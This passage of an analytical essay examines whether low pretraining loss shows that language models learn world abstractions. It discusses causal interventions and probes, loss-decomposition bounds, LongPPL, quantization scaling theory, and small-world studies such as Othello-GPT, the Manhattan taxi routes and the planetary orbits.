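A model may not use the information that a probe reads from it, even if the probe is perfectly accurate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One circuit checks each pair and then compares the two results. Another calculates the answer directly from all four objects and separately records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record. A probe could read whether the first pair matches from either circuit, but changing that value would alter the answer only in the first circuit.

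Researchers could apply this test to a language model by changing its activations. They would run the model on the story with the working freezer, replace one layer's activations with those from the story with the unplugged freezer, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the activations at that layer encode the state of the ice cream, the prediction should change from "frozen" to "melted".

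The replacement may also carry over the word "unplugged", so later layers could still be relying on a surface cue. Harding therefore describes more selective interventions. An "ablate" intervention reduces the information about one property, and a "modify" intervention shifts the encoded property towards a chosen value. Both should leave the information that can be decoded with probes about other properties nearly unchanged. If ablating the state of the ice cream makes the model's predictions worse, the model was using that information.

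To be convincing, a change to the model's representation of the ice cream's state should affect related predictions as well as the probability of the word "melted". For example, it should change the model's predictions about whether the ice cream will drip when the tub tips over and whether a spoon will go in easily. If only "melted" becomes more likely, researchers may have found something that controls that word rather than a variable for the ice cream's state.

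Failed interventions can be misleading too. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction from the activations does not test whether the model needs the information, because the same information may remain elsewhere, where a new probe could find it. Harding adds that later layers may compensate for the change. They may also receive activations so unusual that the output goes wrong for unrelated reasons.

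Successful interventions are evidence of an abstraction only if there are limits on what researchers may change. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task if the interventions can be complicated enough. Even the circuit that never uses its record would count as comparing the pairs if researchers could rewire other parts of it during the test. In a neural network trained on a version of the pairs task, a much simpler change was enough. No group of individual units matched the steps of comparing the pairs, but rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer revealed them. Geiger and colleagues think a simple match like this is more likely to predict what the network will do with new inputs.

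### When an internal state is wrong

Harding sets three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. These criteria resemble the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of representations as internal entities that correspond to the world in ways a system can exploit.

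Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, changing that representation from verb to noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Similarly, if a model predicts frozen ice cream in an unplugged freezer because its internal state is wrong, correcting that state should correct the prediction.

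A surface cue can appear to meet all three criteria. An internal variable that records whether the word "freezer" has appeared carries information about whether food is frozen, because the two usually go together. The model uses this variable, and the variable is wrong when the freezer is unplugged. Harding requires an intervention to leave other properties unchanged, so researchers can check whether it has also changed the information about the word. But she accepts that if two properties are too closely correlated to change separately, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

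Philosophers call a similar difficulty the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) attributes to Jerry Fodor. Suppose the same internal state occurs when a model processes stories about working freezers and stories about unplugged ones. The state might mean "cold" and be wrong about the unplugged freezers, or it might mean "cold, or in something called a freezer" and never be wrong. The paper concludes that a theory based on causes must also consider the state's function in the larger system.

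*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects to defining representation relative to a particular task. In the ice cream example, requiring an abstraction to carry over to new cases serves much of the same purpose as the misrepresentation criterion. A variable for temperature and a variable for the word "freezer" have the same value in ordinary kitchen stories but different values in the balcony story.

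### The lookup-table objection

In theory, a system could behave perfectly without any abstractions. The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could respond identically to every possible input while only one is intelligent. His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) defends such tests but calls the possibility of memorised answers the best argument against them.

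A lookup table that listed every possible context with the correct next-token probabilities would have no excess loss. It would pass every variant of the ice cream story without containing a variable for temperature. The limit claim therefore has to allow for a predictor that lacks the abstraction but predicts exactly as if it had it.

The usual reply is that no real model could store such a table. If five tokens are plausible at each position, which is roughly the average uncertainty that Hoffmann's entropy estimate implies, there are 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, plausible passages of 40 tokens. Chinchilla has 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters, so each parameter would have to store more than 10¹⁷ passages. The training text also would not contain most of these passages.

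This reply rules out a complete table, but not a large collection of surface cues. The rule "freezer means frozen" and a list of exceptions for unplugged, broken and open freezers would take up little space. A variable for temperature takes up less space than such cues only when the model must predict many things that depend on temperature, such as whether the ice cream drips, how hard it is to scoop and whether it is safe to eat. Geiger and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise as methods replace memorised answers. Whether this happens for a particular fact about the world depends on the training text and on what else takes up the model's capacity.

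We also should not expect a model's abstractions to resemble ours. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to the lookup table, not to every unfamiliar way of processing information.

### Partial abstractions

A model can have an abstraction that works in some contexts and not in others. Geiger and colleagues describe a child who can tell whether two shapes or two faces are the same. If the child fails when arrows replace the faces, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness does so, at best, within a limited domain. Similarly, a model might keep track of frozen food in a kitchen but not frozen samples in a laboratory, or do so over three sentences but not thirty. Harding also treats representation as a matter of degree, because interventions are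 never perfectly selective. In her view, the threshold for counting something as a representation depends on what researchers want to explain.

Even an abstraction limited to the kitchen differs from a collection of surface cues, because the same variable should account for the predictions about the unplugged freezer, the open door and the tub on the table. Intervening on that variable should change all three predictions, whereas intervening on one of several separate cues would leave the other predictions unchanged.

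This complicates the marginal claim, that any drop in loss shows a model has gained an abstraction. A model that already tracks whether food in a kitchen is frozen could lower its loss by extending the same variable to laboratories, without gaining a new abstraction.

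## How much of the loss one abstraction accounts for

According to premise 2 of the pretraining thesis, once a model has learned the easy patterns, its remaining excess loss lies in cases that need facts about the world. One way to test this is to ask how much loss such cases could account for. For any one abstraction, the answer is a product:

contribution to loss = how often the abstraction matters × bits it saves each time

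### Frequency times bits

Branwen's sentence about Janelle in *The Scaling Hypothesis* has 73 characters with the correct pronoun, "she". A model that assigns equal probability to "he" and "she" has 1 bit more loss on the sentence than one that assigns all the probability to "she". Averaged over 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, which agrees with Branwen's estimate of less than 0.02.

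That figure describes a text made up entirely of such sentences. In ordinary prose the contribution would be smaller, because most sentences don't contain a choice like this. The frequencies below are invented, except for the first:

| What the model learns | How often it matters | Bits saved each time | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelle's pronoun, in that sentence alone | once in 73 characters | 1 | 0.014 |
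| The same kind of pronoun in ordinary prose | once in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Whether a character is alive or dead | once in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Whether a freezer is working | once in 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.000003 |

Understanding freezers lowers the loss by less than a bit because a surface cue already predicts the right answer in most cases. Suppose the food is frozen in 95% of stories about freezers and melted in the other 5%. A model that has learned only these proportions has an average loss of 0.29 bits on the choice between the two, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Understanding freezers can therefore lower its average loss by at most 0.29 bits.

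These amounts are so small that a model could gain or lose the ability to track who is alive without any visible change in its loss curve. The estimated excess loss of Kimi-K2-Base, about 0.045 bits per byte, is 450 times the contribution of the alive-or-dead abstraction. Even Delphi's unusually good forecasts were off by 0.018 nats per token on average, or roughly 0.006 bits per character, 60 times that contribution.

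Some abstractions matter much more often than these. A variable for temperature helps predict words about cooking, weather, illness and engines, and its contribution to lowering the loss is the total across all these topics. One missing fact can also affect many words. If a model doesn't represent whether the heroine survived, it may predict "funeral", "widower" and "grave" badly too.

But this second effect is limited. Suppose the model divides its probability equally between the story in which she lived and the one in which she died, and otherwise predicts perfectly. It then gives the rest of the text at least half the probability that it would get from a model that put all its probability on the correct story, so its extra loss on all the later words together is at most 1 bit. The loss can be greater only if the model also fails to use the later text, for example by still treating both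 stories as equally likely after the text has described her funeral.

### Reasoning backwards from a low loss

People usually apply the argument in the other direction, inferring from a model's low loss that it must have some abstraction. That inference requires knowing how low the loss would need to be.

Suppose that situations of a certain kind make up a fraction f of all positions in the text, and that the model's average excess loss over all positions is e. If its average excess loss is e₁ in those situations and e₂ everywhere else, then

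e = f · e₁ + (1 − f) · e₂

Excess loss is a divergence, so e₂ can't be negative. It follows that

e₁ ≤ e/f

With e = 0.05 bits, which is close to the estimate for Kimi, and f = 0.0001, the bound is 500 bits. A model that guesses at random whether someone is alive loses only 1 bit. One that gives equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan's vocabulary loses less than 16 bits, so even a completely ignorant model could satisfy the bound.

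The table gives the bound on e₁, in bits, for other values:

| Average excess loss e | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 | f = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

For a situation that occurs at one position in 10,000, the bound rules out guessing only when the excess loss is below 0.0001 bits, 500 times less than in the example. Hoffmann's formula implies that ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the excess, so a 500-fold reduction would take about 17 tenfold increases in compute. This extrapolation is not a literal forecast, but it shows that the bound becomes useful only very near the limit.

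The limit claim therefore extends only partly to imperfect models. A model with a small excess loss e is guaranteed to predict well only in situations that are common compared with e, so no single level of loss above the minimum is low enough to require every abstraction.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all of the model's excess loss falls on one kind of situation. Real models presumably spread their errors more evenly, so a model with an excess loss of 0.05 bits may well track who is alive, though its loss alone is not enough to prove this.

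The small effect of one abstraction on loss is a bigger problem for the marginal claim. If a text has one comma in every hundred characters, a model that learns to save 1 bit on each comma lowers its loss by 0.01 bits per character. It would have to learn a hundred abstractions like the alive-or-dead one to lower its loss as much. A drop of that size is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of learning took place.

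Loss can even fall while a model gets worse at something. *Language model scaling laws and zero-sum learning* proposes that, during training, the parameter changes that would improve predictions of different tokens come into conflict, so that lowering the loss on one token raises it on another. The paper reports evidence that this helps explain why the improvement in loss abruptly slows. Such a conflict could make a model worse at predictions that depend on a rare abstraction and better at predicting a common phrase, while its average loss still fell.

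### Measuring the tokens that matter

If the average loss hides rare abstractions, we can average over only the tokens that depend on them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, did this for tokens that depend on distant text. They began with LongEval, which tests whether a model can find the number on a named line in a very long list. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the model to find the line. In two models, perplexity on the number correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens barely correlated with it.

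Ordinary text has no marked answers, so the researchers looked for tokens that a strong model predicts much better when it has the whole document:

long–short difference = log P(token | whole preceding text) − log P(token | last K tokens)

They counted a token as a key token if this difference was above 2, meaning the whole text made the token more than about 7.4 times as likely. The model also had to give the token a probability of at least about 14% with the whole text, which excluded tokens that were hard to predict even then. On LongEval, the two criteria together separated the answers from the other tokens with up to 98.2% accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2.

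LongPPL is a model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues calculated it for various models on 50 of the government reports, using the last 4,096 tokens as the short context, and compared it with scores on three benchmarks for long texts. A correlation near −1 means that lower perplexity goes with higher scores:

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
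| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

So loss can be an excellent measure of an ability when researchers compute it on the tokens that depend on that ability, but useless when they average it over all tokens.

The researchers also changed the training itself by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on books, with up to five times the normal weight on tokens that depended on distant text. After 200 steps, the model's accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary training on the same books. With scientific papers instead of books, the new weighting raised accuracy only from 14% to 16%. At least in the first case, ordinary loss seems to have provided too weak a training signal for something the model could learn from the same text.

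Finding a number in a list is not an abstraction in the sense used here, and LongPPL's method would be hard to extend to physical common sense. Comparing long and short contexts picks out tokens that depend on distant text for any reason, including the repetition of a name from 5,000 tokens earlier. The method also needs a strong model to select the key tokens. When Fang and colleagues used each model to select its own key tokens, LongPPL no longer distinguished good models from bad ones. Finding the tokens that depend on knowledge of freezers might similarly require a model that already has this knowledge.

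Later work has found further limits to LongPPL. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes documents with fewer than 10 key tokens, because LongPPL was sometimes extremely high on them. Any measure of rare events is likely to have this problem. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures for judging different styles of step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62, possibly because the reasoning was too short for distant text to matter.

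The benefit of distant text is also spread over more tokens than the small share of key tokens suggests. According to *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings, and improved more tokens than it harmed. Many of these improvements may be very small, and some may come only from helping the model identify the kind of text, a possibility Scheibner and colleagues raised.

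### Different kinds of text improve at different rates

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* divides the loss by kind of text instead of by token. If the loss on each kind falls as a power of the compute F, the ratio between two kinds is also a power of F:

ratio of losses = γ · F^Δβ

Here γ is the initial gap and Δβ is the difference in the rate of improvement, so the gap narrows when Δβ is negative. For models trained on Nemotron, a mixture of web pages and synthetic rewordings, the loss on science and engineering questions from MMLU fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute grew a hundredfold. The loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to a fitted value of 1.61. The humanities loss was 29% higher at first but only about 3% higher at the end, which gives a Δβ of about −0.05.

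The training corpus affects how quickly such gaps close. In models trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, the gap between the humanities and the sciences narrowed only from 21% to 12% over the same range. The loss on regional varieties of English didn't always converge with the loss on American English. It fell faster for regions that had more English speakers online when researchers collected the samples, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 depending on the corpus.

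This is what we would expect if frequency largely determines what a model learns. It also means that how much an abstraction lowers the loss depends on the mix of text in the corpus. Knowing who is dead, for example, helps more if the corpus has more novels and less if it has more computer code. But these comparisons use total loss, which includes the entropy of each kind of text. If one kind of text is less predictable than another, its loss will fall more slowly in percentage terms even if the model learns equally fast from both.

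### What averaging throws away

Two models can have the same average loss but make very different predictions. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 50% at each of ten positions, for a loss of 1 bit at each. Another gives it 93% at nine positions and 0.18% at the tenth. The second model loses about 0.1 bits at each of the nine positions and 9.1 bits at the tenth, which also averages to about 1 bit. If the tenth position is the one that depends on an abstraction, only the second model has clearly failed to learn it.

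In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences help to forecast abilities. They trained a neural network on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the model's accuracy on 66 tasks during the rest of the run, using the accuracies so far and the model's probabilities for 256,000 separate tokens. Its predictions were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, was wrong by 3.56 points, even though it received the true average loss at each later checkpoint.

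A version of the network given only past accuracies achieved about 90% of this improvement, and the token losses supplied the other 10%. Adding the average loss to the accuracies gave no overall benefit. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, the error was 1.38 points without any losses, 2.27 with the average loss and 0.74 with separate token losses. On MMLU the three versions were almost equal, at 2.11, 2.08 and 2.02.

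The token losses therefore contain information about abilities that is missing from their average, but for most forecasts the amount is modest. Hu and colleagues don't identify which tokens carry this information. The network might be detecting tokens that depend on physical facts, or it might be detecting that a model was trained on a lot of text in the style of the test.

### Smooth loss from separate skills

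If a model learns many separate things, why does its loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps. They call the things a model learns quanta. A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or a method of addition, which a model either has or lacks. Their theory makes three main assumptions:

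1. Prediction depends on which quanta the model has learned.
2. Models learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequency with which text requires each quantum follows a power law, so the k-th most common one is needed in proportion to k^−(α+1).

In the simplest version, each token needs at most one quantum, and every quantum saves the same number of bits when it is needed. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an excess loss equal to the total frequency of all the quanta it lacks, multiplied by the bits that each would save. Adding up these frequencies gives

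excess loss ∝ n^−α

If the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count, the excess loss is also a power law in parameters, as scaling studies find. For data, the theory assumes that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. If the minimum were 1,000 and a fact about freezers mattered once in a billion tokens, the model would need a trillion tokens to learn it.

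Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task that met its assumptions. Each input was a string of zeros and ones that included a code for one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common than others. Loss on each subtask fell suddenly once the network was large enough or was trained on enough data, and it generally fell earlier for the more common subtasks. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly as a power law.

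The results for language models were more mixed. The researchers recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for the Pythia models, a family trained on the Pile in many sizes. The loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which the theory can explain only if predicting those tokens takes several quanta. The sharp drops might also be noise, since the researchers didn't compare several training runs with different random starting points at each size.

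They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped together those that would change its parameters in similar ways. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, but most contained predictions of the same token. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't strictly test it.

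If the theory is right, a model may have to learn a great deal to reduce its loss slightly. The Pythia models had an exponent α of about 0.083. At that rate, a model would have to learn about 4,200 times as many quanta as it already had to halve its excess loss. This supports Branwen's view that the last bits contain the most, at least if we count separate things learned. A version of the marginal claim is also true under this theory, since every drop in loss comes from a new quantum. But the name of a village mayor is a quantum just as addition is, so the last bits could consist mostly of names.

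Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, called quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a mathematical model of how data cluster, instead of assuming one. However, this model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and at the same time, rather than one after another.

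### From excess loss to mistakes

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, connect excess loss with understanding more directly. They use an example from Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If the text then asks "Who feared violence?" and a model divides its probability equally between the two groups, its loss on the answer is 1 bit. All of this is excess loss, because a person would be certain of the answer.

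In this theory, a small change in total loss can have a large effect on behaviour because mistakes come from the excess, the part of the loss above the entropy of the text. Most of the total is entropy, which never changes. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text may lower the total only slightly, but it removes about half of the excess.

The theory depends on what Arora and Goyal call the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption. A cloze question is a multiple-choice question about a passage, like the one about the councilmen. Arora and Goyal assume that, for suitable questions, a model's average loss on the answers stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on ordinary text. This comes close to assuming premise 2, that the remaining loss consists of failures of understanding.

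In support, Arora and Goyal prove that some suitable questions exist. If a model has an excess loss of ε nats at some position, there is a two-answer question that it gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). The question asks which of two lists contains the next word, and they admit that such questions are fairly artificial. These questions test prediction itself, so they can't show that prediction requires anything deeper.

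The bound is also weak at realistic values. Chinchilla's average excess is 0.25 nats according to Hoffmann's formula, and for an excess of that size the bound allows an error rate of 71%, which is worse than guessing. A sharper form of the inequality behind the proof would allow half that. To guarantee an error rate below 10% at a given position, the original bound requires an excess below 0.005 nats there. Because ε applies to a single position, a low average doesn't guarantee a low error rate in rare situations.

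The more ambitious part of the theory is about combinations of skills. It assumes that an unknown process picks skills at random and produces a piece of text that requires all of them. From this and the scaling law, Arora and Goyal derive that a model becomes competent at combinations of skills almost as quickly as at the individual skills. With 10,000 skills there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, far more than any training corpus could include. A model competent at even 10% of them would have to handle combinations it had never seen.

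This would be evidence against memorisation. But the result depends on the assumption that text mixes skills at random, and real writers combine some skills constantly and others almost never. The story about an unplugged freezer is hard because it combines familiar things in an unusual way.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves a bound that takes account of how common a task's text is. It covers classification tasks that someone could solve using the true probabilities of the next word. For example, a film review is probably favourable if "great" is a more likely continuation than "terrible". For a model whose loss is within ε of the best possible, the bound is

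loss on the task ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here τ is the loss that would remain even with the true probabilities, and B limits how heavily the classifier may weight any one word. The number γ depends on how well the training distribution covers the task's texts. If those texts make up a fraction f of the training distribution and are otherwise typical of the task, γ is at least f, so the bound contains the same ratio of excess loss to frequency as e/f.

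For the earlier values of 0.05 bits (0.035 nats) and f = 0.0001, setting γ equal to f makes the square root about 26 even when B is only 1, far above the loss from guessing between two answers. The guarantee is strongest for tasks whose texts are common in the training data and gives almost no information about rare ones such as the unplugged freezer.

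## Tests in small worlds whose rules are known

Premise 3, that memory and surface cues cannot replace abstractions, is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody can list everything that determines the next word. Researchers have therefore trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, on sequences from much simpler worlds: a board game, a street map, planetary orbits and small random processes. They know each world's rules and its true state at every step, so they can check whether a model that predicts well also represents the rules and state.

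### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. Each move was chosen at random from the legal ones, so a perfect predictor would give every legal move equal probability. Which moves are legal depends on where the black and white discs are.

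In new games, the model's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another model, trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games that did.

Probes then recovered the board from the activations. A linear probe misclassified at least 20% of squares, but a probe with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 25% when it was trained on an untrained network's activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Linear probes had done worse with the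 original labels because a disc that stays black belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the activations to make one disc appear to have the other colour, and compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game could produce. The model's representation of the board therefore counts as an abstraction, at least for predicting moves.

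### One board, many local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, to work out the board by replaying the game move by move. Othello-GPT has eight. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite later work that analysed the network and found a "bag of heuristics". One heuristic is that if someone has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake.

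The model doesn't always need the complete board either. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Towards the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average. The model seems to use the board and some shortcuts at the same time.

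These findings conflict less than they seem to. A network can represent and use a variable even if it computes that variable with hundreds of rough rules. Because a network with eight layers has to do much of its work in parallel, even an exact method could look like many separate checks. The findings still weaken premise 3, which treats surface cues and abstractions as alternatives, because in Othello-GPT many local cues seem to add up to something close to an abstraction.

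Vafa and colleagues tested whether models trained on Othello could use the board for new tasks. They gave each board an invented label, fine-tuned each model on small sets of labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same answer for two different games that reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one (0.71). When they fine-tuned another type of network to output the board, many of its boards were wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The network had apparently kept only as much information about the board as predicting moves required.

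### A street map from taxi routes

The earlier study *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The three training sets contained 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks.

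All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and a probe recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of points.

But predicting a legal next move may require very little knowledge of the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a predictor that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions. If the players move at random, it has zero excess loss until the first column fills.

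The researchers therefore looked further ahead. Their compression measure tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Their distinction measure tests whether it recognises that some continuations differ when two routes lead to different states. They also applied both measures to Li's Othello models, including one trained on championship games. In the table, 1 is a perfect score, and the distinction column gives the share of true differences that the model recognised.

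| Training data | Sequences | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi: random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | about 112,000 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello: random legal games | 20 million | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. The researchers generated 30 continuations after one route and counted a failure if the model gave any turn in them a probability below 1% after the other route. If each continuation had 30 turns, and each turn had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below that threshold, the model would fail about 59% of the time.

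But occasional mistakes don't seem to explain the other results. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

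When the researchers introduced detours by replacing 1% of the turns with other legal turns chosen at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. When they instead used the legal turns to which the model gave the lowest probability, replacing 10% of the turns reduced the share to 6%. The random-walk model was much less affected. With 75% of its turns replaced, it still completed 74% of routes with random detours and 51% with the least likely ones.

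### Finding the map inside the model

A model's internal map may still be coherent even if the map drawn from its routes is not. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the random-walk model's activations. To test whether the model used this information, they changed its activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model then chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection and none when they made no change.

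Researchers tested individual streets by inserting an intersection, giving the model a turn and checking which intersection became more active. The correct intersection came first for 77% of streets and was in the top five for 93%.

The failures seem to come mainly from the model losing track of where the taxi is. The model stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap, and when the signal for the current position is weak, a wrong intersection can become more active. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. In the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection from both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94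 that failed.

Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. That supports the researchers' explanation, but a score of 0.69 still means many failures. The result also doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest paths. In a newly trained one, the researchers could identify only 13% of intersections with 90% accuracy.

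Architecture also affects performance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers greatly improved performance on the taxi task, while making each layer wider barely helped. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrow model with 48 layers produced legal rides more often than the much wider original (96.7% against 91.5%). Its internal map was only about as good as the original's, but it did better because it lost track of its position less often.

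They also followed this narrow model through training. It first learned which intersections allow the same turns, and only later learned to tell those intersections apart. This order resembles Branwen's account, in which crude solutions lower the loss first and more precise ones follow. But the model largely kept the crude grouping, which was useful because its next turn is still legal if it confuses two intersections with the same legal turns.

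### Planets without Newton's law

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn the law of gravity from planetary positions. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

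F = G · m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, the predictions were poor. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, such as cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and none was Newton's. The same procedure found the correct law every time for a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

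This test may be harder than it looks. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its orbit gives almost no information about it. But this does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance from the sun.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the original study turned positions into tokens. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own token, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring intervals as unrelated. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' internal representations with an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances difficult to calculate.

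They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates in a simpler world, with one planet per system and a sun of fixed mass. What the models represented depended on how many earlier positions they received:

| Positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the model represented forces, as in Newton's theory. With 100, it represented the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Johannes Kepler's earlier description. These results come from probes, without interventions, so the models may not have used what the probes found.

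The longer context also gave lower prediction errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating each step from the force. So in this world the better predictor had the less fundamental abstraction. An ellipse also describes any other planet that orbits undisturbed, but not a comet that passes close to Jupiter, and these data contained no such comets.

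### Keeping track of what is hidden

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board exactly. More often, a sequence leaves the state of the world uncertain, and a predictor can at best assign a probability to each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent these probabilities, known as belief states.

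One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. Each new token x changes the belief b according to Bayes' rule:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

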